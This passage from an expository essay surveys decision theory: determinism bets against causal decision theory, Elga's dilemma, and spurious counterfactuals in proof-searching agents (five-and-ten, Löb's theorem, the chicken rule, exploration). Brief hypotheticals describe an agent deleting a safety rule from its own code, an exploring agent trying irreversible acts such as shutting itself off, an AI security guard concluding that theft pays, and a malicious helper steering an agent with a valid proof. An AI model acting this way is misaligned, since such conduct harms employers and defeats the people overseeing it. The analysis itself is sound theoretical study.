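Suppose Suzie lowers her hand, and imagine a world where a small miracle makes her raise it instead. That world has the same Christmas Day as ours. P is about that day and about *our* laws, so it is still true there, and Suzie would have won $10. But she wins only because a law has failed. Ahmed shows that, across all the worlds that matter to CDT, bet 1 pays $10 if the laws break in the next few minutes, which Suzie is certain won't happen, and loses $1 if they don't.

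P could instead be the claim that the robot's code, run on this morning's input, outputs "bet 2". An engineer could check this claim from the log, whereas nobody can inspect the world of ten million years ago. A robot that treats its code and input as fixed but its output as free would take bet 1 every morning and lose every time. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* describes the same kind of dependence between two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input.

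Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. He thinks it goes wrong by judging an act by how it does across many nearby worlds when the agent has better information about the actual one. He compares this to a tennis bet in which an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If their next match is on clay, you should ignore the 95% figure.

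A defender of CDT could answer that this is only Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where two-boxers already accept that they will leave with less. Ahmed replies that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred bet 2, and that the causal theorists among them insisted that CDT must recommend it too. He adds that few people expect to meet a perfect predictor, but many sensible people believe in determinism. The payoffs also differ from those in Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred leaves with $1,001,000, whereas nobody wins $10 on bet 1 unless a law of nature fails.

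Someone could also say that Suzie does cause the past, because a cause is just something an agent can use to control something else. Ahmed answers that every action would then cause all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this result is about causation.

The conflict remains without determinism, but CDT looks better. In Ahmed's chancy version, the laws leave an 80% chance that a certain past state matches Suzie's choice. Bet 1 wins $3 on a mismatch and loses $1 on a match. Bet 2 wins $1 on a match and loses $3 on a mismatch. On average, bet 1 loses 20 cents and bet 2 gains 20 cents, but CDT still favours bet 1. Here, though, one in five people who take bet 1 wins the $3. Anyone who takes both boxes against a 99% accurate predictor has already accepted this sort of result.

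### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's companion case is about the laws themselves. Let L be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature and have no exceptions. You are 95% sure of L, and you can bet on it or against it for a prize of one dollar, so you should obviously bet on it.

The small-miracle account gives the wrong answer. The table assumes that you are equally likely to make either bet whether or not L is true, and that if L is false, it would be false whichever bet you made.

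| How things actually are | Probability | Prize if you bet on L | Prize if you bet against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you bet on it | 0.475 | $1 | $1, because a miracle would make L false |
| L is true and you bet against it | 0.475 | $0, because a miracle would make L false | $0 |
| L is false | 0.05 | $0 | $1 |
| Expected prize | | $0.475 | $0.525 |

So an agent that is 95% sure of a law would bet against it. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats an example from Cian Dorr that shows how odd this is. Frank has spent his career defending L, which is true. On the small-miracle account, if somebody had put a glass of water on his lectern, L would have been false, and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a mistake.

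Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ all the way back, mostly in microscopic ways. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that CDT then gives the answers Ahmed wants. On Dorr's view, if Suzie had raised her hand, the distant past would have been slightly different and P would have been false.

But agents that hold the laws of nature fixed can lose other bets. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, supposes that you are certain how the universe began. Bet A pays $10 if it began that way and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if it began that way and $11 otherwise. You should take A, since you are certain it pays $10. But if you hold the laws fixed and are going to take A, you will think that the universe would have begun differently if you had taken B, and that B would have paid $11. If you are going to take B, you expect $1 and think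 that A would have paid nothing. B looks a dollar better in both cases, so you take it, even though you are certain that it pays only $1.

### Elga's dilemma

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga, 2021) proves that no theory in a very large family gets all these bets right, so a causal decision theorist can't solve the problem by switching to another of that family's ways of imagining an action. In all of these theories, an agent supposes that it performs an act, which turns its probabilities into new ones that make the act certain, and then takes the expected value. EDT gets the new probabilities by conditioning, and most versions of CDT get them by imaging or something like it.

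Elga describes two choices. In the first, you raise your hand to affirm L or keep it down to deny L, and you care only about being right. You think L is more likely than not, so you should raise your hand. In the second, the acts and probabilities are the same, but you no longer care about L. Let H be the proposition that the world's state at the start of 1900 was such that, given L, you now raise your hand. You get a large prize if H is true and a small extra reward for keeping your hand down. H's being true corresponds to the million being in the opaque box. Since you can't influence the year 1900, by CDT's usual reasoning you should keep your hand down.

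Write $P^R$ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and $P^K$ for those on the supposition that you keep it down. If L is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. If H is true and you keep your hand down, L must be false. To get the bet on L right, affirming it has to be likelier to succeed than denying it, so $P^R(L)$ has to exceed $P^K(\neg L)$. Elga's proof can then be put in one line:

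$$P^R(H) \;\geq\; P^R(L) \;>\; P^K(\neg L) \;\geq\; P^K(H)$$

So H is more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand. If the prize for H is large enough, this difference in probability outweighs the small reward for keeping your hand down, so you raise it, which is the equivalent of taking one box. For example, if L has a probability of 0.9 on either supposition, H has a probability of at least 0.9 if you raise your hand and at most 0.1 if you don't. If the prize for H is $1,000,000 and the reward for keeping your hand down is $1,000, raising it has an expected value of at least $900,000 and keeping it down has an expected value of at most $101,000.

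The same reasoning shows why an agent can't hold both L and H fixed. If the probabilities of L and H stayed the same under both suppositions, H would have to be at least as probable as L but no more probable than not-L. That is impossible for anyone who thinks L is more likely than not.

A causal decision theorist therefore has to refuse to bet on a law she believes, take only one box when the past determines what it contains, or abandon this family of theories. Elga thinks each option is defensible but chooses none, and says he wishes no choice were necessary.

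### Crossing out what can't happen

Howard Sobel and James Joyce replied that such cases aren't real decisions, because if the past already settles what Suzie does, she has only one option and decision theory can't help her choose. Joyce limited this reply to cases where the payoffs depend on what the past determines, so that ordinary choices still count as decisions in a deterministic world.

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) answer with a case where the past rules out one of three acts but leaves the other two open.

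| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Act C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

The agent has a real choice whichever column is actual. If the columns are equally likely, causal decision theory (CDT) values A at about $33 and B and C at about $7 each. But A pays $100 only in the column that rules it out, so an agent that takes A gets nothing. Taking B or C is certain to pay $10.

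Under their remedy, the agent first rules out, for each act, the states in which performing that act would break a law. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states and calculates the act's expected value as CDT does. A is now worth nothing, while B and C are worth $10. For Suzie, bet 1 now loses $1 and bet 2 wins $1. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the agent has no states to rule out, so it still takes both boxes.

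Sandgren and Williamson accept that "if Suzie had taken bet 1, she would have won $10" may be true, but hold that it is irrelevant to her choice because she knows she can't bring that about without breaking a law of nature. They deny that this is a form of EDT. The agent excludes an outcome because aiming at it would be futile, whereas ordinary evidence about the state, such as a reliable predictor's guess, gives her no reason to exclude any outcome.

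The remedy depends on how sure the agent is. If Suzie is only 99% sure that the past settles her choice, a strict rule crosses nothing out and she takes bet 1 again. A rule that crosses out whatever is unlikely enough needs a threshold, which looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave this problem open. The remedy also doesn't fix the bet on the laws. For that, their *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two further repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds where the past, the laws and the different choice all hold together.

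Kment objects that one problem shouldn't need two unrelated solutions, and describes a bet for which the remedy still gives the wrong answer. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. Raising your hand wins a dollar if the past determined that you wouldn't raise it *or* the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins a dollar if the past determined that you wouldn't raise it *and* the coin landed tails. You win 40% of the time if you raise your hand, because only heads can help you, and 60% of the time if you keep it down. But either act can win or lose without breaking the laws of nature, so by Kment's calculation the remedy rules out neither result and still favours raising your hand.

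### Combining EDT and CDT

Kment's own rule, which holds fixed every fact the decision doesn't affect, needs an addition when those facts may rule an act out. The agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts, including the laws, allow it. This leads to a mixture of the two standard theories:

$$U(A) = w\,EV_{\text{EDT}}(A) + (1-w)\,EV_{\text{CDT}}(A)$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does A, given that they allow A. The agent calculates the EDT value assuming these facts settle it, and the CDT value assuming they don't. Suzie is certain that they do, so $w$ is 1 and she takes bet 2.

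The theory handles Ahmed's cases without a separate fix for each, but it no longer recommends two-boxing in many versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent starts with even odds on each act and on the million. If the agent is certain that nothing settles its choice, one box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000. If the agent is certain that the past settles its choice, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. Kment acknowledges that the values jump when the agent moves from thinking that the past makes one act 99.99% likely to thinking that it makes one act certain. Kment replies that the assumption "the facts allow this act" carries no information in the first case and a great deal in the second.

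The jump worries me less than how little belief in determinism it takes to change the choice. Suppose the agent gives determinism a 10% chance. For either act, half the deterministic cases rule it out, so $w$ is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Taking one box is then worth about $526,000, and taking both is worth about $475,000. With these figures, the agent takes one box if it gives determinism more than about a 0.2% chance. A causal decision theorist would therefore have to give up two-boxing, her best-known verdict, unless she were almost certain that determinism is false.

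Kment's theory can also imply that an agent should bet against a law it believes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and determines that you deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and determines that you affirm it, and a 30% chance that L is false and nothing settles your choice. You are therefore 70% sure of L. To evaluate affirming L, you set aside the 60% case, which leaves a 10 in 40, or one in four, chance that L is true. To evaluate denying L, you set aside the 10% case, which leaves a 30 in 90, or one in three, chance that L is false. By this evaluation, denying L is more likely to be right, so you deny it. Kment accepts this result.

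### Letting the question decide

McNamara thinks the mistake is to hold the same things fixed in every decision. On this view, each decision raises a question about the background, and the agent holds the answer fixed. The answer must be something the agent's choice doesn't cause. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so the agent holds the laws fixed and bets on L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box holds, so the agent takes both boxes.

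Ahmed's bet on the past raises two competing questions. Asking whether P is true gives the original table, which favours bet 1. The other question is whether the laws hold. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of L and splits the remaining 2% evenly.

| | L is true (0.98) | L is false, P is true (0.01) | L is false, P is false (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 | −$0.89 |
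| Bet 2 | $1 | $1 | −$10 | $0.89 |

The agent can't hold both answers fixed, because L and P together rule out bet 1. McNamara solves this by allowing every similarity ordering of the worlds the agent considers possible. The probability of "if I took bet 1, I would lose $1" then equals the conditional probability of losing given bet 1. So the theory agrees with EDT here, and the agent takes bet 2.

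This fits the way people change what they hold fixed from one conversation to the next. But the agent needs a way to tell which questions a decision raises, and the answer can affect what it does. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem worked by calculating what the laws imply, that problem would also seem to raise the question of whether the laws hold, which might favour taking one box.

### Two ways out of the proof

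In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) defends both causal verdicts that Elga found incompatible. Fusco treats the laws, L, as a predictor of whether you will raise your hand, given the state of the world in 1900. As you begin to lean towards raising it, you get evidence that L predicted this, and so evidence for H. Elga's proof gives you the same probabilities in both choices and changes only the payoffs. Fusco argues that the probabilities can differ too, because the payoffs pull you towards different acts and your probabilities shift as you deliberate.

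If this works, CDT is consistent, but Suzie still seems to lose her dollar. Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of $p$, so no change in her probability for P will make her switch. An agent that followed Fusco would also have to track its own deliberation, since what it should believe about the past depends on which option it is leaning toward.

Gallow keeps both the past and the laws fixed and gives up a principle of logic. If the robot had taken the tunnel, its computer would have worked properly, and its code and input would have been the same. But a properly working computer with that code and input would have sent the robot over the bridge. On standard accounts, at least one of these two counterfactuals is therefore false, because both are about the same imagined worlds. Gallow accepts both and denies that we can always combine claims about what would have been true to infer another.

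CDT then gives the right answer to Gallow's bet on how the universe began and to a matching bet on whether a miracle occurs. Elga's proof doesn't apply, because the weights no longer have to come from a single probability function. But planners routinely combine consequents. For example, if the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived at 8:40, and the customer would have been at home until 8:45, so it would have delivered the parcel. A robot that used Gallow's theory would need to know when combining consequents is safe.

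### What a deterministic robot can use

Suppose the robot's route depends on the rain and a stored seed, and the robot has observed neither. It knows that its planner is deterministic, and the four probabilities for route and traffic are the same as before. Imaging and interventions gave 28 minutes for each route.

On Kment's theory, the robot follows EDT because it is certain that facts it can't affect settle its route. It expects the trip to take 25 minutes through the tunnel and 32.5 over the bridge, because it again treats taking the tunnel as a sign of quiet roads. It could remove this correlation by reading its own inputs first, but it can't always do that. Kment's rule is precise enough to program, but ordinary programs are deterministic, and most that knew this about themselves would follow EDT even when choosing a route.

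Sandgren and Williamson's rule gives 28 minutes for each, since rush hour in the tunnel breaks no law and contradicts nothing the robot knows about its code. In the bet on its own output, the rule excludes the two impossible combinations, and the robot wins its dollar. To apply the rule, the robot needs only a causal model and a list of the combinations its code rules out. This makes the rule the most usable causal reply for a program, at least when the robot is certain what its code rules out and the payoffs aren't linked to a coin toss, as they are in Kment's example.

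Gallow's theory also gives 28 minutes, because the traffic doesn't depend on the route. McNamara's gives the same answer if the relevant question is how heavy the traffic is. But a programmer would still have to specify when the robot may combine consequents, or how it finds the relevant question. Fusco's reply doesn't specify what the robot should hold fixed when it estimates a travel time.

Sandgren and Williamson's rule has a limit too, because it permits an act only if at least one state remains after crossing out the states that rule it out. Suppose the robot works out, before comparing the routes, that its code will output "bridge". Every state then rules out the tunnel, so the rule forbids the tunnel however fast it would have been.

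## What if the agent can predict its own choice?

A robot may work out from its own code that it will take the bridge. It can then check that choice only by comparing it with a tunnel trip it knows it won't make.

The five-and-ten problem is a simple version of this situation. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It cares only about money and knows everything about its situation, including its own code. It should obviously take the $10, but it is surprisingly hard to write a general procedure that makes such an agent do so.

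An agent that knows it will take the $5 can't condition on taking the $10, just as the robot couldn't condition on the tunnel once it had crossed the bridge:

$$P(\text{gets 10} \mid \text{takes 10}) = \frac{P(\text{takes 10 and gets 10})}{P(\text{takes 10})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if a deterministic agent has an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every action except the one it will take has probability zero. The agent can't avoid this by not working out what its code will do, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, and the output of a known program on a known input is a logical truth.

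### An agent that searches for proofs

An agent could use proofs instead of probabilities. In the pseudocode below, A is the agent and U is the universe, which returns the amount of money the agent gets. Each can refer to the other's code.

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
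    if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though it would receive whichever bill it took.

The problem arises because the arrow stands for the material conditional, the "if" of ordinary logic. "A → B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are true.

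### Löb's theorem

The proof that misleads the agent relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about its own proofs, because a number can encode a proof. Write □P for "PA has a proof of P". As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it, the theorem is:

$$\text{if PA proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then PA proves } P$$

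Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though we believe that whatever PA proves is true. When P is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P, and suppose that PA proves L. That proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves that L is provable. From these two results PA proves P, so by the assumption P is true. This shows that if PA proves L, then P, which is equivalent to L. Every step of this argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves L and, by the same reasoning as above, P.

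Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P, with a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent then has a proof that the $5 leads to more money, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

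All five steps follow from the two programs, so PA can carry them out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent eventually finds a proof and takes the $5.

The proof is correct. P is true, but only because the agent leaves the $10, and it leaves the $10 because it has proved P. The counterfactual "if the agent had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" is still false, since the universe would have paid $10. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines a spurious counterfactual as a low evaluation of an action that an agent can prove only because the evaluation is self-fulfilling.

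Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) then described a case in which the agent doesn't search for proofs itself. Somebody gives it a proof that a certain action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. A malicious helper can choose a valid proof that leads to a bad action, so checking proofs for errors doesn't protect the agent.

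Because the agent eventually stops searching, the full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such versions exist, but Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P may have to be than the proof of □P → P. So it isn't clear exactly how long the agent has to search before it finds the proof that misleads it. An agent that gives up early takes the $10 by default, and here it does better than one that searches for longer.

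### Searching in a different order

The same argument doesn't work for the mirror image of P, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10, and if it takes the $5, it gets $0". Even if PA proved this sentence, the agent would take the $5 if it also found a proof that favoured the $5. To rule that out, PA would have to prove that it never proves conflicting sentences, which it can't do because it can't prove its own consistency. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), abramdemski attributes this asymmetry to the agent's code, which searches for a proof that favours the $5 and takes the $10 by default.

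The agent could treat the two bills alike by looking for any proof about what each bill leads to, starting with the shortest, and then taking the bill with the better outcome. This works in this universe, where the agent would take the $10 because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. It can fail in a more complicated universe, because a spurious proof depends on the agent's code and can reach its conclusion without working through what the universe does. If the universe did a long calculation before paying out the same amounts, the genuine proofs would get longer and the spurious one would hardly change, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

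*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a class of such agents. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent has an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence, so it never misses a proof.

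Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with $5, the list for the $10 bill starts with $0, and the agent knows this. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then PA also proves every sentence that begins "if the agent takes the $10", including "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". Since $0 comes first on the list, the agent records $0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the $10.

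By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs, the first payoff on each list and the rule for breaking ties. If both lists start with $0, the agent takes whichever bill the tie-breaking rule favors. If both start with $10, the highest payoff possible, it takes the $10. In this case, a proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to record $10 for that bill and take it, so no such proof can exist if PA proves only truths.

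Benson-Tilsen proved that starting every list at the top is the only order that guarantees the best action when the agent knows only the actions and the possible payoffs. This order works much like a rule that Vladimir Nesov had proposed, often called the chicken rule. Under Nesov's rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If PA is sound, the rule ensures that no such proof exists, so the agent never has to take an action for this reason.

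*A solution to spurious counterfactuals* arrives at the same rule for searches of limited length. If the agent can prove an action's utility in *n* steps, the rule ensures that it can't prove in *n* steps or fewer that it won't take that action. So it can't reach a conclusion about the action sooner by first proving that it won't take it. The post also jokingly applies the rule to people, so that someone who concluded that they would never scream as loudly as possible in public would have to do it.

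Benson-Tilsen notes that the chicken rule works by undermining the agent's knowledge of itself, and that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The direct translation is to take any action the agent assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

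### A spurious verdict without self-prediction

The chicken rule stops the agent from proving that it won't take an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which that isn't enough. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would yield 10.

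Suppose the agent takes action 1. It does so only if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA can verify the steps of the search, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 leads to 0.

This argument can also be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent never finds a proof that action 1 leads to 10, and it settles for 5.

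This time, PA never proves that the agent won't take action 1, because such a proof would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. Adding the chicken rule to the agent's code therefore changes nothing. The example was aimed at Scott Garrabrant's conjecture linking genuine counterfactuals to proof length. It also shows that an agent can reach a false conclusion about an action without first predicting that it won't take it.

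Changing the agent's logic is a more radical remedy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referential sentences and three rules: an agent that can prove an implication and its "if" part can prove its "then" part; if the agent can prove something, it can prove that it can prove it; and the agent can prove every theorem. Many standard logics of knowledge combine these rules with the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If we add self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem makes such a logic inconsistent. The paper offers two logics that avoid this and still describe knowledge and belief in a fairly human way. Using either one would block the derivation of P, but if an agent used the material conditional and learned some other way that it would take the $5, it could still show that the $10 pays nothing.

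### Adding uncertainty

A real agent is never completely certain what it will do, because even if it knows its code perfectly, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory. Every action therefore has some probability above zero, so conditioning on it is well defined.

But the answer may not be sensible. Suppose the agent will take the $10 only if a cosmic ray has damaged it, and a damaged agent needs a $20 repair. Given that it takes the $10, it expects $10 − $20 = −$10. Given that it takes the $5, it is almost certainly undamaged and expects about $5. So it takes the $5, which is why only a damaged agent would take the $10. Taking the $10 wouldn't cause damage, but the agent can't tell this from the conditional probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent that would pay a large sum to be reset if it found itself taking the best action.

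Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual spurious reasoning about the case where it does.

The same difficulty arises in recent work on agents that predict themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour. Such an agent predicts both its actions and its observations, and learns about the universe from both. It chooses by conditioning on each possible action, but this is undefined for actions to which it gives zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every course of events has nonzero probability. An agent satisfies this assumption if it gives some credence to a universe where everything happens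 at random.

This assumption makes the calculation possible, but what the agent expects from an action it never takes may then depend heavily on the random universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a further assumption, the agent's predictions become accurate. But the theorem covers only the events that the agent actually brings about, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about the bill that the agent never takes.

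An agent can also go wrong by trusting its own competence. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version of the problem. The agent reasons that it always takes the most money, so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be worth more than the $10. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a professor who wonders what would follow if he slashed the tyres of his own car. He wouldn't do that without a very good reason, so perhaps he would have needed an excuse to miss some dreadful event. That may be a fair inference about a professor who has slashed his tyres, but it doesn't give a professor who is still deciding a reason to slash them.

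### Trying the other action

An agent could find out what the $10 pays by sometimes taking it. Suppose it faces the same choice many times and picks a bill at random in one round out of fifty. About once in a hundred rounds, it will randomly take the $10 and learn that it gets $10, not the $0 it predicted. This method is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter used for a small quantity.

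An agent that explores actually takes the action, whereas an uncertain agent only thinks it might. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, the commenter Gurkenglas suggested that the agent should always leave a tiny probability ε of taking the other bill. If the agent found the spurious proof, it would expect 5(1 − ε) + 0 × ε = 5 − 5ε. But it would really get 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε on average. The spurious prediction would therefore be false even if the agent acted on it.

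Garrabrant replied that the proposal works only if the agent really takes the $10 with that probability. Merely believing in the small chance would make things worse, because the belief would be unjustified. But an agent that really tries every action will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

Garrabrant also described how the spurious proof can come back. The agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. The agent ignores any proof about its own action, because there is always a chance that it will explore. But it can still prove that its twin takes the $5, and therefore that taking the $10 would pay nothing.

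An agent with an excellent method for handling uncertainty can still keep taking the $5 if it never tries the $10. A logical inductor, which Levine describes, prices mathematical sentences like shares, so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent could treat these prices as probabilities for what its own code will do. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017), such an agent doesn't reliably learn to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. A trader can bet that taking the $10 leads to a low payoff, with the bet void if the agent takes the $5. If the bet deters the agent from taking the $10, it is always void, and the trader never loses money. The commenter cousin_it replied that agents with an oracle for provability avoid the problem without a chicken rule, so the fault may lie in approximating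 such an agent.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. One way to prevent such predictions is for the agent to take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, much as the chicken rule requires.

But then the agent learns what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read its code. The job pays $100 a night, and the goods in the warehouse are worth $50. An agent that steals only when a rare random draw tells it to will probably get the job, since the interviewer can't foresee the theft or may excuse it as a one-off. On the nights it steals, it ends up with $150, so it concludes from experience that stealing earns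 it $50 more than honesty. If it then starts stealing routinely, the interviewer will see this and not hire it, so it will earn nothing.

The data from exploration accurately showed what happens when the agent explores, but not what happens when it chooses as it normally does. Garrabrant makes the related point that if an agent's private random bits affect nothing else in the world, acting on them is like an intervention from outside, so the agent can use them to follow causal decision theory. That works for the two bills, but it leaves out how the interviewer responds to what the agent normally does.

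### Is the alternative impossible?

The chicken rule and exploration both keep the agent from being too sure of its own action, but the agent may still find out afterwards. Suppose a robot knows that it runs program A and takes action X. Later it runs A again on the same input and sees that the output is X. Saying that the robot could have taken action Y seems to require a world where A outputs Y on that input, which is logically impossible. A counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is called a counterpossible.

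One way to avoid impossible worlds is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes. While the agent is deciding, it doesn't know which of several actions it will take. It can work out which material conditionals hold for each and pick the action with the best guaranteed outcome. Once it knows what it did, every conditional about the other actions is trivially true, but it no longer needs them to decide.

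This fits the way proof-searching agents work, but it has the same weakness. If the agent becomes sure of its action too early, it runs into the five-and-ten problem again. It is also hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer with a faster computer could have worked out the action in advance, and the material conditionals about the alternatives would then give that observer no information. An agent could instead use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic rather than define them as ratios, which avoids 0/0. It would still need some way to set them for actions it never takes.

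The other solution is to let the agent's code depend on its policy, meaning everything it would do in response to each possible series of observations. If the robot had taken action Y, it would have been running a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked at its code, so the imagined world is consistent. The spurious proof also no longer applies, because it relies on program A taking the $5, and an agent that considers taking the $10 supposes that it isn't running A.

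This is a form of backtracking, and it can change a lot. If the robot's code were different, its programmers must have written something else, and something must have led them to do so. If an agent has faced the same two bills a hundred times and always taken the $10, then to evaluate the $5 it has to imagine a program that would take the $5 even after all that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where the payoffs vary wildly and the $5 bill often comes with a $100 bonus. The agent might then take the $5 because of a bonus that its own world doesn't offer.

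Defenders reply that it would be even stranger to suppose that a program built to get the most money takes the smaller bill. That may be true, but the agent needs an accurate estimate of what taking the $5 would pay in its own world, and the least strange explanation of why it would take the $5 may not provide one.

### Editing one choice

The agent could limit the damage by imagining a program exactly like its own except for its output in the present situation. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* builds an agent on this idea. The universe becomes a function that takes an agent as its input, and an operation called CounterfactuallyDoing takes an agent, a situation and a choice. It returns a new agent that makes that choice in that situation and otherwise behaves like the original. The agent then searches for proofs of sentences of this form:

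```
U(CounterfactuallyDoing(Self, this situation, 5)) = x
U(CounterfactuallyDoing(Self, this situation, 10)) = y
```

The edited agents in these sentences return 5 or 10, so it is easy to prove that *x* is 5 and *y* is 10. The original agent's action no longer matters. Löb's theorem doesn't help prove anything else, and the order of the search makes no difference.

A commenter agreed that this works for the two bills but objected that it is basically causal decision theory, since the operation does the same job as Pearl's intervention. If so, it might fail on the harder problems that people developed proof-searching agents to solve. The post acknowledges one such failure. Suppose the agent plays a game against a program that reads its code and cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. An agent edited to always cooperate would cooperate anyway, so the program defects against it.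 The original agent concludes that cooperation is pointless and defects too.

*$1000 USD prize circular dependency of counterfactuals* includes the claim that spurious counterfactuals arise in the five-and-ten problem only because people use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. The edited agent's success supports this. But someone first had to write the universe as a function that takes the agent as an input, and when an agent is part of the world, nothing already marks which part of the world to treat as that input.

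### The view from outside

People who read about the five-and-ten problem can easily see that taking the $10 is better, because they look at the problem from outside. They can put different agents into the same universe and compare how much money each one gets. To do this, they must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. The agent inside the problem sees only one history, which includes the agent itself. Perhaps correct counterfactuals exist only for someone outside the problem, and the agent just makes up its own.

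The commenter Shmi takes a similar view in the discussion of *Decision Theory*, arguing that an agent that took a different bill would be a different agent. An agent that examines its code and sees that it takes the $10 therefore doesn't need to deliberate further. Nesov asks in reply what the agent should do if it sees that it takes the $5. If it always goes along with its prediction, it can't correct a bad one. Working agents do make decisions, and some ways of making them lead to more money than others, even if no counterfactual is correct.

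People seem to handle such choices without a theory. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 and be unable to correct it by reasoning. Another commenter, Ian Televan, suggests that people avoid contradictions by selectively ignoring what they know. They picture themselves with each bill and don't ask why they would have taken the smaller one. According to abramdemski, the unsolved part is specifying what the agent should ignore so that it reliably does well. The delivery robot can ignore what it knows about its planner when it estimates the travel time through the tunnel, but the would-be security guard can't ignore its own code so easily, because the interviewer has read it.

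## What changes with the choice when others copy or predict the agent?

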